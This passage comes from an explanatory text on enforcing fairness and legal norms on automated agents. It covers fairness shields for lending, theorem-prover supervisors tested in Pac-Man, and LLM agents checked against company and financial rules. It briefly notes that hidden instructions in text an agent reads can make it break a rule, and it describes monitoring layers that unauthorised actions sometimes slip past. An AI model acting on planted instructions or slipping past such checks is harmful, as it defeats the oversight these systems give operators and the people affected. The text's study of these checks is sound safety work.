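V(h) = Σ P(x) · min{ V(h, follow), c + V(h, change) }

The sum runs over every kind of applicant x who might come next, and c is the cost of changing the recommendation for that applicant. The infinite value at the end makes the bound hard, because no finite reduction in cost can offset it.

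Suppose two people apply, each equally likely to come from group A or group B. The model recommends approval for 80% of applicants from A and 40% from B. The allowed gap is 0.5, and every change to a decision carries a penalty of 1. If both applicants come from the same group, the gap is 0 whatever the decisions. If they come from different groups, the gap is 0 when they get the same decision and 1 when they don't, so the shield has to give the second applicant the same decision as the first.

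Say the first applicant came from A and got a loan. The second comes from B with probability 0.5, and the model recommends refusing 60% of such people, so the expected number of later changes is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The other cases work the same way:

| First applicant | Probability | Expected cost if the shield follows the model | Expected cost if it overrules the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A, model recommends approval | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 + 0.2 |
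| From A, model recommends refusal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0.3 |
| From B, model recommends approval | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.4 |
| From B, model recommends refusal | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 + 0.1 |

Following the model is cheaper in every row, so the expected number of changes is

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.28

This is also the probability that the model would have broken the rule without a shield. If the costs were different, the shield might overrule the first decision too. Suppose the first applicant is from B and the model would refuse them. Approving them instead lowers the expected later cost from 0.4 to 0.1, so it is worth doing if changing that decision costs less than 0.3.

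The second applicant's outcome now depends on the first applicant's. If the model recommends refusing a second applicant from B, that applicant gets a loan if the first applicant came from A and was approved, but not otherwise. When applying first, someone from A has an 80% chance of approval and someone from B has a 40% chance. When applying second, both have a 60% chance.

In the same example, the observed gap is zero in every run, but averaged over the two places, the probability of approval is 70% for A and 50% for B. The difference comes from the runs in which both applicants belong to the same group, where the shield has nothing to compare. A shield of this kind enforces a rule about the counts in each trace, which is weaker than requiring both groups to have the same probability of approval.

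### Counting instead of remembering

With 100 applicants, two groups, two recommendations and two possible decisions, there are 8¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But demographic parity depends on only four numbers: the applicants and the approvals in each group. Two histories with the same four numbers have the same future costs, so the software needs only one entry for both. Over 100 decisions, there are about 4.6 million possible combinations of these numbers.

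The computing time therefore grows as a power of the horizon instead of exponentially. Cano and colleagues computed a shield for 100 decisions in about a second, using 30 megabytes of memory. Their equal-opportunity shields track six counters, and computing one for 75 decisions took 1.5 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory.

The calculation needs the probability of each kind of applicant, which the lender has to estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the shield may make more changes than necessary, but it still meets the bound as long as the estimate gives every kind of applicant who can appear a nonzero probability. The probabilistic shields in the previous section require a much stronger assumption. In the experiments, the shields were calculated as if the model were equally likely to recommend approval or refusal.

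### Tests on four datasets

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets: Adult (predicting income), COMPAS (reoffending), German Credit and Bank Marketing. They trained models in five ways, four of which already included some fairness correction, and drew people from the data one at a time. They allowed gaps ranging from 0.05 to 0.2 and simulated 30 runs for each setting. Without a shield, the models exceeded the allowed gap in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, but with one they never exceeded it at the horizon.

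The loss of accuracy differed greatly between the two criteria. The next table gives this loss, as a percentage of the unshielded model's accuracy, for an allowed gap of 0.1 and models trained without any fairness correction. For comparison, the last column gives the loss from answering "no" for every person, calculated from the paper's data.

| Data and groups | Demographic parity shield | Equal opportunity shield | Always answering "no" |
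|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 1.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Adult, race | 1.2% | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| Bank, age | 8.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.8% | 18.4% | 16.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 1.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| German, age | 3.5% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| German, gender | 0.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% |

For demographic parity, the loss was small except in the bank data, where only 2.6% of people belong to the smaller age group. A run of 100 decisions includes two or three people from that group on average, so each decision about one of them changes the group's rate a lot.

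The equal-opportunity losses are close to those from always answering "no". In the German data, for example, 70% of people have the favourable label, so refusing everyone would be right 30% of the time. The shield cut the age model's accuracy from about 75% to about 31%. This suggests that the equal-opportunity shields often met the bound by refusing nearly everyone, which makes both groups' rates close to zero, but confirming this would require counting the approvals.

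A likely reason is that the bound has to hold for every possible sequence, including lopsided ones. Suppose the allowed gap is 0.1 and the first 99 of 100 applicants all come from A. If the last one comes from B, B's approval rate will be either 0 or 1. To allow for that possibility, the shield must approve at most 9 or at least 90 of the 99 applicants from A, even if nobody from B ever arrives. Equal opportunity makes this worse because it counts only qualified applicants, which leaves fewer people to compare.

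Equal opportunity also requires the shield to find out after each decision whether the person was qualified. The datasets contain that information for everyone, but a real lender would learn it only for the people it approved (the "selective labels" problem) and would have to estimate it for the people it refused.

### Fair periods, unfair total

Regulators often check fairness every quarter or every year, so a lender might run the same shield afresh in each period. The first section's monthly filter showed how this can go wrong, and it can go wrong even if the gap is zero every time. Take two periods of ten applicants:

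| | Approved from A | Approved from B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Period 2 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.8 |

The lender treated the groups alike in each period, but most people from B applied when it was refusing everyone. Less extreme periods can cause the same problem, as they did with the monthly filter.

Cano and colleagues propose three shields for repeated periods, each with a guarantee that depends on who applies.

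The Static-Fair shield runs the same fixed-horizon shield in every period. It guarantees fairness over all periods combined if the number of applicants from each group is the same in every period, which almost never happens.

The Static-BW shield (for "bounded welfare") keeps each group's approval rate inside a fixed band, such as 30% to 40%, in every period. Each group's overall rate must then be inside the band too, so the two groups' overall rates can't differ by more than 10 percentage points. The guarantee requires enough applicants from each group in each period, at least ten for a band of this width. With only two applicants, the approval rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, all of which are outside the band.

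The Dynamic shield recomputes its plan at the start of each period, using all earlier decisions. It also needs enough applicants from both groups. Suppose the two groups' approval rates may differ by at most 0.05, and the lender has so far approved 1 of 2 people from A and 49 of 98 from B. In the next period, 99 people from B apply, followed by one more person. If that person is from B, A's rate stays at 0.5, so B's rate must end between 0.45 and 0.55. If the person is from A, A's rate becomes 1/3 or 2/3, and B's rate must be within 0.05 of whichever it is. No set of decisions on the first 99 applicants works in both cases, so no shield can guarantee that the gap stays within the limit.

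The tests used models without a fairness correction and ran for ten periods of 50 decisions. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for demographic parity and the second is for equal opportunity. The accuracy losses are ranges across datasets for an allowed gap of 0.1.

| Shield | Assumption held | Fairness held | Accuracy loss, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 0%, 0% | 95.7%, 100% | 2.0–8.5% |
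| Static-BW | 43.8%, 4.1% | 83.1%, 56.4% | 6.0–11.9% |
| Dynamic | 100%, 49.8% | 100%, 100% | 0.5–2.1% |

The Dynamic shield was the best of the three, but its record on equal opportunity was partly luck, since its guarantee applied in only half the cases. Static-Fair's perfect score on equal opportunity came with accuracy losses of up to 62%. Cano Córdoba explains that once their assumption can no longer hold, the Static-BW and Dynamic shields stop intervening until the next period. A lender would need an alarm for this, because a shield in this state otherwise looks the same as one with nothing to correct.

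A guarantee about the running total can also hold despite a large gap in a single period. Suppose 25 people from each group apply in every period, and the lender approves equal numbers from both groups in the first nine. In the tenth, it approves all 25 people from A and none from B. The gap in approval rates over all ten periods is 25/250 = 0.1, so a shield with a limit of 0.1 would not intervene. For demographic parity, the Dynamic shield lost less accuracy in later periods, probably in part because past decisions made up a growing share of the total.

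### Energy shields

The shields described so far tend to leave the model's decisions unchanged until the bound is at risk, then override them completely. With a Dynamic shield, the gap usually ends just below the limit. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) propose a shield that intervenes at random, with a probability that grows as past decisions become more unfair.

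Energy shields have two targets, running fairness and limit fairness. Running fairness requires the measure to stay within a tolerated range at every moment after a burn-in period. The burn-in is necessary because a few decisions can produce only a few rates. After four decisions, for example, the approval rate can't be between 0.6 and 0.7. Limit fairness requires the measure to settle in a narrower, desired range in the long run. A lender might tolerate a gap of 0.15 but aim for one below 0.075.

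The simplest case has a single sequence of choices. Suppose a website should show two companies' adverts equally often, but its software picks the first company's advert 70% of the time. Let x be the first company's share of the adverts shown so far. The engineer chooses a pivot, here 0.5, and an energy function that is zero at the pivot and rises on both sides, here

energy = 4(x − 0.5)²

When x is above the pivot, the shield accepts every advert for the second company and replaces some adverts for the first, each with a probability equal to the energy. Below the pivot, it does the reverse. The replacement probability is 1% at x = 0.55, 16% at 0.7, and 64% at 0.9.

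Above the pivot, the chance that the next advert belongs to the first company is 0.7 × (1 − 4(x − 0.5)²). If this is less than x, the share tends to fall, and if it is more than x, the share tends to rise. It settles where the two are equal. Writing d for x − 0.5 gives

2.8d² + d − 0.2 = 0

The positive solution is d = 1/7, so the share settles near 0.643. The energy there is about 0.082, so the shield changes 0.7 × 0.082, or about 5.7%, of all decisions, which equals the distance between 0.7 and 0.643. Cano and colleagues proved that for a single sequence, the long-run share of changed decisions always equals the distance the shield moves the average. No method could move the average that far with fewer changes, since each change adds or removes only one advert.

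The share settles above the pivot, because the energy at the pivot is zero and the software would move the share back towards 0.7. To bring the share to 0.5, the energy at 0.5 must be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so the engineer must set the pivot below 0.5. The shield then changes 20% of decisions.

For running fairness, the paper guarantees an upper limit on the probability that the share is outside the tolerated range, and this limit shrinks exponentially as decisions accumulate. In the example with the pivot at 0.5, suppose the tolerated range is 0.4 to 0.8. After 4,000 decisions, the formula limits the probability that the share is outside the range at that moment to about 4.6%. It takes about 13,200 decisions for the formula to limit the probability that the share is outside the range at any later point to below 5%. The true probabilities are far smaller, so when designing a shield, the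 software calculates the early probabilities exactly and uses the formula only for the distant future.

Under the limit guarantee, the average eventually enters the desired range and stays there with probability one, but there is no date by which this is certain to have happened.

### Energy shields for two groups

For demographic parity, the shield tracks the gap between the groups' approval rates. When A is ahead, it turns some of A's approvals into refusals and some of B's refusals into approvals. Take the earlier lender, whose model recommends approval for 80% of A and 40% of B. The gap settles at zero if the energy there is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. The approval rates become

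0.8 × (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.57 for A, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.29 ≈ 0.57 for B

The shield changes 23% of the model's decisions for group A from approval to refusal, and 17% of its decisions for group B from refusal to approval. If the groups are the same size, that is 20% of all decisions.

Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with the Static-Fair and Dynamic shields on the Adult, German and COMPAS data. All three had to keep the gap within 0.15, and the energy shields also aimed for 0.075 in the limit. These are the averages over 18 combinations of dataset, group and model after 500 decisions:

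| Shield | Final gap | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shields produced the smallest gap, partly because they had a stricter target. The Dynamic shields only had to stay within 0.15, and did so with a quarter as many changes. A fairer test would have given the Dynamic shields the 0.075 limit too. After 500 decisions, the final gap was above 0.075 in five of the 18 cases with a Dynamic shield and in one with an energy shield. A lender that only has to pass a periodic inspection would probably prefer the Dynamic shield.

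### When the decision-maker changes

The limit guarantee assumes that the model keeps recommending approval at the same rate. If that rate is fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate it from past decisions and still reach its target. If the rate drifts, because the lender retrains the model or different people apply, no shield can guarantee convergence to a chosen point unless it practically takes over the decisions.

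Cano and colleagues proved that, for a single sequence, an energy shield eventually keeps the average between two values that depend only on the energy function, whatever the decision-maker does. For the function 4(x − 0.5)², these values are 0.25 and 0.75, a range too wide to be much use. A steeper function from the paper's experiments, 1 − e^(−128(x − 0.5)²), narrows the range to about 0.43 to 0.57. With the software that picks one company 70% of the time, the steeper shield changes about 16% of decisions instead of 5.7%. A shield that is more robust to drift therefore intervenes more often, even when nothing is drifting.

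The shield can also be slow to react, because it responds to the average since the start. Suppose a website has shown 10,000 adverts, half for each company, and a faulty update then makes its software choose the first company every time. After another 1,000 adverts, the first company's share is only about 0.545. At that point, the shield with the gentler energy function is replacing fewer than 1% of adverts.

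The fixed-horizon shields handle drift better in one respect, because they meet their bound even if their estimates are wrong. But the bound covers only approval rates, so it doesn't limit how decisions affect people's credit scores or who applies next year. Cano and colleagues say their recursion could account for such effects given a model of them, but leave this for future work.

### Changing a person's outcome because of their group

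A fairness shield gives different decisions to people with the same recommendation because they belong to different groups. An applicant from group A who is denied a loan this way could reasonably object to being turned down to correct a statistic that came from decisions about other people.

The law may support that complaint. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against any applicant by race or sex, which protects people in both groups. In employment, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different pass marks by race or sex. A court that regarded a screening model as a test could apply this ban to a shield. European law also limits automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically favoured women over equally qualified men wherever women were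 under-represented. The lender in the first section's fair-lending audit could not lawfully add race and gender to its risk model, and a shield that uses race brings race back into the decision at a later stage.

One reply is that if biased data led the model to underrate people from B, leaving its decisions alone also treats people differently by group, only less visibly. This is a good reason to correct the model but a weaker reason to use a shield, because the shield can't tell which people from B the model underrated. Penalizing changes more heavily when the model is more confident helps, since the changes then fall mostly on borderline cases, but a biased model can also be confident when it is wrong.

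Another reply is that the shield doesn't have to refuse anyone the model would approve. In the two-group example, the lender could close the gap by raising B's approval rate from 40% to 80%. This changes 20% of all decisions, the same share as the energy shield changes. An engineer could make a fairness shield favor this approach by setting a high penalty for turning an approval into a refusal. The lender would have more defaults, and some of the new borrowers would end up with debts they can't repay.

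The objection also depends on the groups and the stakes. Speaking a customer's language is part of the job in the bilingual team, and a company that loses one advert slot hasn't lost much. *Energy Shields for Fairness* describes its ethical considerations as minimal because its contribution is largely theoretical, but a bank that used the method to balance loans by race would face more serious ethical questions.

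Cano and colleagues also suggest using a shield to adjust the advice that a human decision-maker receives. That person still makes the final choice, but can't know that the advice depends on the applicant's group unless they also see the original recommendation.

Energy shields also have a drawback of randomised policies, which is that identical applicants can get different answers. But randomising spreads the burden more evenly than a deterministic shield does, since a deterministic shield can place most of it on whoever applies last before the deadline. Neither kind of shield makes a refusal easy to explain. US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. If a shield overruled an approval, the true reason would be that the lender had already approved too many people from the applicant's group, which the applicant could use as evidence of discrimination.

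## Reasoning about norms while the agent acts

A fairness shield only has to track a few counts, but many of a lender's other duties have exceptions, take priority over one another, or arise only after a breach. Engineers can store these duties in a norm base outside the agent and have a separate program reason about them before each action.

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, describes a program of this kind. The supervisor works with an agent that is already trained. At each step it receives the agent's situation and a list of possible actions, removes the actions that break a norm, and returns the rest. The agent then takes the remaining action its policy rates highest. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor returns the least bad ones.

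The norm base contains regulative norms, which require, permit or forbid something ("do not proceed at a red light"), and constitutive norms, which state what counts as what ("turning right counts as proceeding"). Constitutive norms are necessary because laws use general terms, while an agent chooses among specific movements.

The supervisor reasons in defeasible deontic logic, whose rules can have exceptions. Strict rules always apply, while defeasible rules apply unless something overrides them. A defeater establishes nothing itself but can stop a defeasible rule from applying. The logic uses defeaters to handle permissions that make exceptions. The theorem prover SPINdle accepts an obligation if some rule supports it and every opposing rule either doesn't apply or has lower priority. An engineer can therefore often add an exception as a new rule without rewriting the old ones. Proof time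 grows only linearly with the size of the rule set.

### One decision in "vegan" Pac-Man

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating food pellets while avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm base forbids eating ghosts.

Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2,3), a scared ghost is directly to the north at (2,4), and there are no walls nearby. The supervisor handles the decision in four steps:

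1. It translates the situation into facts: Pac-Man is at (2,3), the ghost is at (2,4), and the ghost is scared.
2. It adds rules about range. A ghost is in range of a move if it is at most one cell from where the move would take Pac-Man, because the ghost might move too. This ghost is in range of going north and of standing still.
3. The prover applies the ban on eating ghosts. For the move north, the rule is: scared ∧ in north range ∧ O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north). A similar rule forbids standing still.
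4. The supervisor returns south, east and west, and the policy picks the one with the highest expected score.

The Pac-Man version of the supervisor removes an action only if the prover can derive a ban on it. This is fast, because the prover runs once per step, but it doesn't work for duties that an agent can fulfil in more than one way. Suppose a lender must notify a customer, and either a letter or an email counts as notice. The program can't express a duty to send one or the other. If an engineer adds rules that make each obligatory, the rules conflict, because the agent can take only one action at a time.

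Neufeld later added a second version that supposes the agent takes each possible action in turn and checks whether any obligation would remain unfulfilled. It accepts both the letter and the email, but the prover has to run once for every action.

### When every action breaks a norm

Pac-Man can get trapped in a corridor between two scared ghosts, where any move might mean eating one. The supervisor then compares the actions by how many norms each would violate. For the second version, Neufeld proved that the chosen action violates as few norms as possible.

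Counting violations also handles duties that arise from a breach, which linear temporal logic could not express properly. Neufeld added a norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In a recorded case where Pac-Man was trapped, moving would have broken two norms and standing still only one, so the supervisor told it to stand still. The merchant from the earlier example also behaved as people would want. It crossed the dangerous area it could not avoid, gave up its goods when attacked, and then took a safe route around the second dangerous area.

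The drawback is that every norm has the same weight. A lender's supervisor would leak a customer's data, which breaks one norm, to avoid sending a letter late and without the required leaflet, which breaks two. Engineers can give a norm more weight by adding a second norm against the same conduct. Neufeld did this to protect the blue ghost more than the orange one, and in 1,000 games Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones. The result depends on how many norms the engineer writes for each kind of harm, which a lawyer reading the norm base could easily miss.

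### Results in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues first ran 100 games per setting. The dissertation extends the tests to batches of 1,000, with most of the experiments taken from Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. The table shows results for policies that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Norms | Games | Won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
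|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87% | 1,504 | 1.70 |
| Vegan | 100 | 92% | 1,212 | 0 |
| Vegan | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Vegan, and no eating power pellets | 1,000 | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, and no entering the areas around power pellets | 1,000 | 0% | −175 | 0 |

In the 100-game tests, the supervised agent lost fewer points than the 340 that 1.7 ghosts are worth, so the vegan norm did little other damage to its play. Pac-Man ate no ghosts in those tests but ate 43 over 1,000 games, and the supervisor's reports show that it was trapped every time. Neufeld also proved that the vegan agent has no compliant move only when it is between two ghosts or in a dead end with one.

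In the last row, winning was impossible because the banned areas contained food that Pac-Man needed. Banning only the power pellets left the game winnable, but the agent rarely won because its policy had never learned to play under that ban. When the supervisor removed the policy's first choice, the second choice was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay there until a ghost caught it.

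The vegan norm alone caused similar trouble in a smaller maze, which had fewer safe places. Pac-Man ate no ghosts, but it won 46.6% of games, down from 68.5%.

### Filtering at run time or punishing in training

Unlike a shield, the supervisor needs no model of the environment, only a description of the current situation. But it considers only the next action, so it can let an agent reach a situation where every option breaks a rule. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route includes a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, but if the street leading there is one-way, the car must then break one rule or another.

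Letting the agent learn from the supervisor's judgements can help. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. The prover checks each action the agent tries during training, and the agent is punished if the prover can show that the action was forbidden. The agent learns separate estimates of its future game score and its future punishments. It can combine them in a weighted sum, or rank them so that avoiding punishments always comes first.

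Neufeld tested both methods on a simplified Pac-Man with a more abstract norm base, in which Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a person was not benevolent, and ghosts counted as persons. Both methods produced the same policy, and Neufeld reports that they worked regardless of the size of the punishment. This is expected with a strict ranking, since no score can outweigh a punishment, but a weighted sum works only if the weight on punishments is large enough.

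An agent trained this way can plan with the norms in mind, but as usual with training penalties, nothing guarantees that the learned policy will comply. Changing a norm also requires retraining, whereas a run-time supervisor can apply a new norm immediately. Neufeld concludes that training and supervision work best together. Training teaches the agent to avoid traps, and the supervisor catches forbidden actions that the agent still chooses.

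The judge during training can also be a language model. *AMULED* trains a reinforcement learning agent on moral feedback from language models. In one test, the agent had to fetch milk quickly while going to crying babies on the way and leaving sleeping ones alone. It learned this almost perfectly, though an agent trained on a hand-written reward did better. That reward was easy to write, because one point for each crying baby and minus one for each sleeping baby was enough. In more complex tasks, it is harder to decide how much each kind of conduct should be worth.

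### Improving a policy under a logical obligation

A third approach includes the obligation when calculating the policy. In June 2025, Makarova and Abbas published a method that looks for the highest-reward policy among those that meet an obligation with a stated probability. In their example, a home-care robot earns more reward for finishing its chores quickly, but must give medicine after breakfast except on fasting days. The reward represents the robot's task, and a logical formula represents its duties.

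The algorithm requires an MDP with known transition probabilities. It starts with a policy that meets the obligation and then goes through the states one at a time:

1. For each possible action, it calculates the probability of meeting the obligation if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards.
2. It discards actions for which this probability is below the required threshold.
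3. It switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if that is an improvement.
4. It stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the algorithm's final policy meets the obligation and is locally optimal, so no permitted change in a single state would improve it. A much better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require changes in several states at once. In a six-state navigation example, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.0, while the best compliant policy had a value of 78.7. Adding random changes helped the algorithm move past such locally optimal policies. Under a stricter obligation in the same example, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

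The other half of the theorem, that the policy always meets the obligation, does not hold for the algorithm as published. Suppose an agent must reach a goal with probability at least 0.5. From the start, it has a 50% chance of reaching a checkpoint and otherwise fails. At the checkpoint, a careful action always reaches the goal, while a quick one reaches it half the time and earns more reward. The careful policy meets the obligation exactly, since 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. When the algorithm considers the quick action, it calculates a probability of 0.5 from the checkpoint, which meets the threshold, and switches. The probability from the start is now

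0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

which breaks the obligation. The proof overlooks the difference between the probability from the current state and the probability from the start. Recalculating the latter before each switch would fix this.

The method is also limited to deterministic policies, although a constrained problem may need a random policy to get the highest reward. It does not yet handle conflicts between norms, which the supervisor resolves with priorities.

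### Rules in ordinary language

The theorem prover and the policy-improvement algorithm need someone to translate the rules into logic, but a language model can read them as written. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) put a company's rules into an AI agent's prompt and instruct it to check every consequential action against them. The agent names its intended action, reviews the rules that apply, explains its reasoning, and then proceeds, corrects its plan or refers the decision to a person. The software selects rules from four levels, with higher levels taking priority: those for all agents, those for one workflow, those for a single agent, and temporary ones for situations such as a supply disruption.

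They tested this on software that manages a supermarket's supply chain, using seven rules and four scenarios, each run ten times with different wording:

| Scenario | Correct response | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 |
| Placing a $45,000 order | Refer to a person | 9 of 10 |
| Contacting an unregistered supplier | Choose a registered one | 9 of 10 |
| Replacing a supplier during a disruption | Refer to a person | 10 of 10 |

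The agent was right in 38 of 40 runs. Both errors came after ambiguously worded requests. In each case, the agent had the right rules and identified the conflict in its written reasoning, but still reached the wrong conclusion. Checking before each action added 0.65 seconds on average.

With 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is about 83% to 99%, and that applies only to these four scenarios. The agent made 19 of the 20 referrals to a person that were needed, and Bandara and colleagues emphasise that all 19 were justified. The one it missed was for an order well above the $10,000 limit for acting without human approval. For a company, that is a more serious error than an unnecessary referral.

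Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent that reasons about rules is more reliable than one with an outside filter, because it can apply a rule's purpose to cases its author didn't foresee. Their experiment doesn't test this, since it includes no agent with an outside filter. Their example of an unforeseen case is the unregistered supplier, which reached the agent through a deceptive request. The rule already limited contact to suppliers in the register, so a simple lookup would have enforced it.

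### Written policies compiled into checks

The rule about large orders is also easy to turn into code:

submit order ∧ amount > 10,000 ∧ ¬approved → block

This would have stopped the order that the agent let through, no matter how the request was worded. But it would let through a $45,000 purchase that someone had split into five $9,000 orders to avoid the limit. A language model that understood the reason for the limit might notice the split, though it might also miss a single $45,000 order.

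Several recent systems, some of which Bandara and colleagues describe, convert policies into checks on an agent's actions. With AgentSpec, engineers write each rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions in tests and added only milliseconds of delay. Another system uses Open Policy Agent, a general tool for enforcing rules written as code. Policy-as-Prompt turns a company's policy documents into instructions for a second language model, which judges the application's inputs and outputs. These instructions are easier to produce than code, but the verdicts depend on the model's interpretation.

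*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots. It keeps the rules as explicit conditions outside the agent, and a separate layer checks each action before it starts and monitors it while it runs. In 1,000 simulated trials, this layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other systems that filtered actions in advance did equally well. Continued monitoring helped when conditions changed during a task, reducing the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. The paper also presents a proof that every action has to go through the layer. This doesn't ensure that the layer judges every action correctly, since 3.8% of unauthorised actions still got past it.

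### Sixteen UK financial-conduct principles

Many financial rules are harder to turn into code than a spending limit. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, built a test harness around 16 principles from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, including fair treatment, suitability of advice and referral to specialists. Given a compliance question, the agent can search the handbook, cite a provision, give an answer or refer the question to a qualified person.

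The harness separates its measures by the kind of evidence behind them. Code can check whether a cited provision exists. A person labels each question in advance to show whether the agent should refer it. A judge scores how well each answer follows the principles. The design uses a language model as the judge, but the experiments used a simpler automatic one. A supervisor outside the agent can block any answer without a citation and refer the question to a person.

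In a 12-question test on a simple agent that wasn't a language model, the supervisor cut the share of questions with an unsafe action from 33% to 8%. It also raised the share of necessary referrals the agent made from zero to two-thirds.

Sarkar then tested a small language model on eight questions, in two runs with the same code, questions and random seed. The untrained model made all the necessary referrals in the first run and half of them in the second. Additional training to improve its answers appeared to halve referrals in the first run and double them in the second. Training aimed specifically at referrals had no measurable effect. Only about a quarter of the questions required a referral, so each change was probably due to a single question. Sarkar concludes that such small tests can't distinguish the effect of training from chance, and recommends larger question sets and repeated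 runs.

The supervisor never intervened in either run. Every answer the model gave included a citation, so the check for missing citations had nothing to block. Runs in which the model failed to make a necessary referral rarely reached a final answer. The check didn't cover the way this model failed, so a log with no interventions could easily be mistaken for evidence of good behaviour. Sarkar also wrote the labels from templates, without a compliance professional, so even a larger test would have measured agreement with one researcher's view of when to refer.

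### Checking a prover and checking a language model

An inspector can verify a theorem prover's reasoning. Neufeld's supervisor saves a report of each violation it detects. The inspector can then rerun the program on the recorded situation with the same norms to reproduce the facts, the rules and the conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, the fault is almost certainly in the facts or the rules.

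Faults of this kind can be hard to find. In one version of the game, with a norm that forbade eating the blue ghost but no other, Pac-Man moved onto a power pellet at the same moment as that ghost. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no norm applied. The game then made the ghost scared, and Pac-Man ate it. The supervisor produced no report because the facts it had showed no violation. Neufeld found the problem only because the game had counted an eaten ghost that the reports did not explain.

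Missing facts can make an obligation look broken or hide a broken prohibition. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms in reinforcement learning, defines an obligation as broken if the known facts don't establish compliance, but a prohibition as broken only if they establish the forbidden act. Under these definitions, a program checking a lender will report that a customer was never notified if the record of the letter is lost, and that data stayed private if there is no record of a leak.

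Errors can also arise when the rules are encoded. Neufeld found that the obvious way to encode permission to turn right at a red light fails in the second version of the supervisor. The car may turn right, but turning right counts as proceeding, which is forbidden at a red light, so the program still reports a violation. Making the permission block the conclusion that the car is turning right corrects the verdict, but any other norm that depends on that conclusion, such as a duty to signal before turning right, would then stop applying.

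A language model avoids this translation, but its written reasoning doesn't prove that it applied the rules. In the supply-chain test, the reasoning was complete in all 40 runs, including the two with the wrong decision. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a model can give different answers to the same question, and that hidden instructions in the text an agent reads can cause it to break a rule. They recommend adding a deterministic check where a company needs certainty.

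A lender that must not charge late fees to customers in financial difficulty could divide the work between a prover and a language model. The prover can apply this norm perfectly once it is given the fact "in difficulty", but defining that fact as, say, "two missed payments" would exclude a customer who writes to say they have just lost their job. The language model could read the letter and supply the fact. An inspector could check the prover's conclusion exactly, but would have to check the model's readings by comparing a sample of them with the letters.

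## Checking a trained policy by proof and by sampling

A shield lets a lender avoid verifying its policy, because its guarantee holds whatever the policy proposes. A lender without a shield has to check the trained policy, either by trying to prove that it obeys a rule for every possible input or by running it many times and counting violations.

### Turning a network into a constraint problem

Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total, z. The function that verification researchers have studied most is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

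Suppose a lender's network has two ReLUs. Its inputs are the applicant's income x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the applicant's group g, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x + g − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − g)

score = h₁ + h₂

and the lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5. Both units use the applicant's group, so the network looks discriminatory. To find out whether it is, the lender can ask whether two people with the same income but different groups ever get different decisions.

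The software writes down two copies of the network, one for each group, and searches for an income x that satisfies all of these constraints:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- score for A = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x)
- score for B = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)
- score for A ≥ 0.5, and score for B < 0.5

A solution would be a counterexample, an income at which someone from A gets a loan and someone from B does not. If there is no solution, that proves this never happens. A second search covers the opposite case.

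Without the max functions, these constraints would be linear, and standard software can solve thousands of linear constraints quickly. Each max creates two cases, because the unit is either active and passes its total on, or inactive and outputs zero. The two copies together contain four ReLUs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, each a separate linear problem.

The limits on x ensure that x − 1 is never positive and x is never negative, so both scores equal x. No number is both at least 0.5 and below 0.5, so the network always treats the two groups alike at the same income.

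If one weight changes so that the score becomes 0.8h₁ + h₂, A still scores x, but B scores 0.8x. The search then finds a counterexample such as x = 0.6, where A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.48. Every income from 0.5 up to, but not including, 0.625 is a counterexample.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

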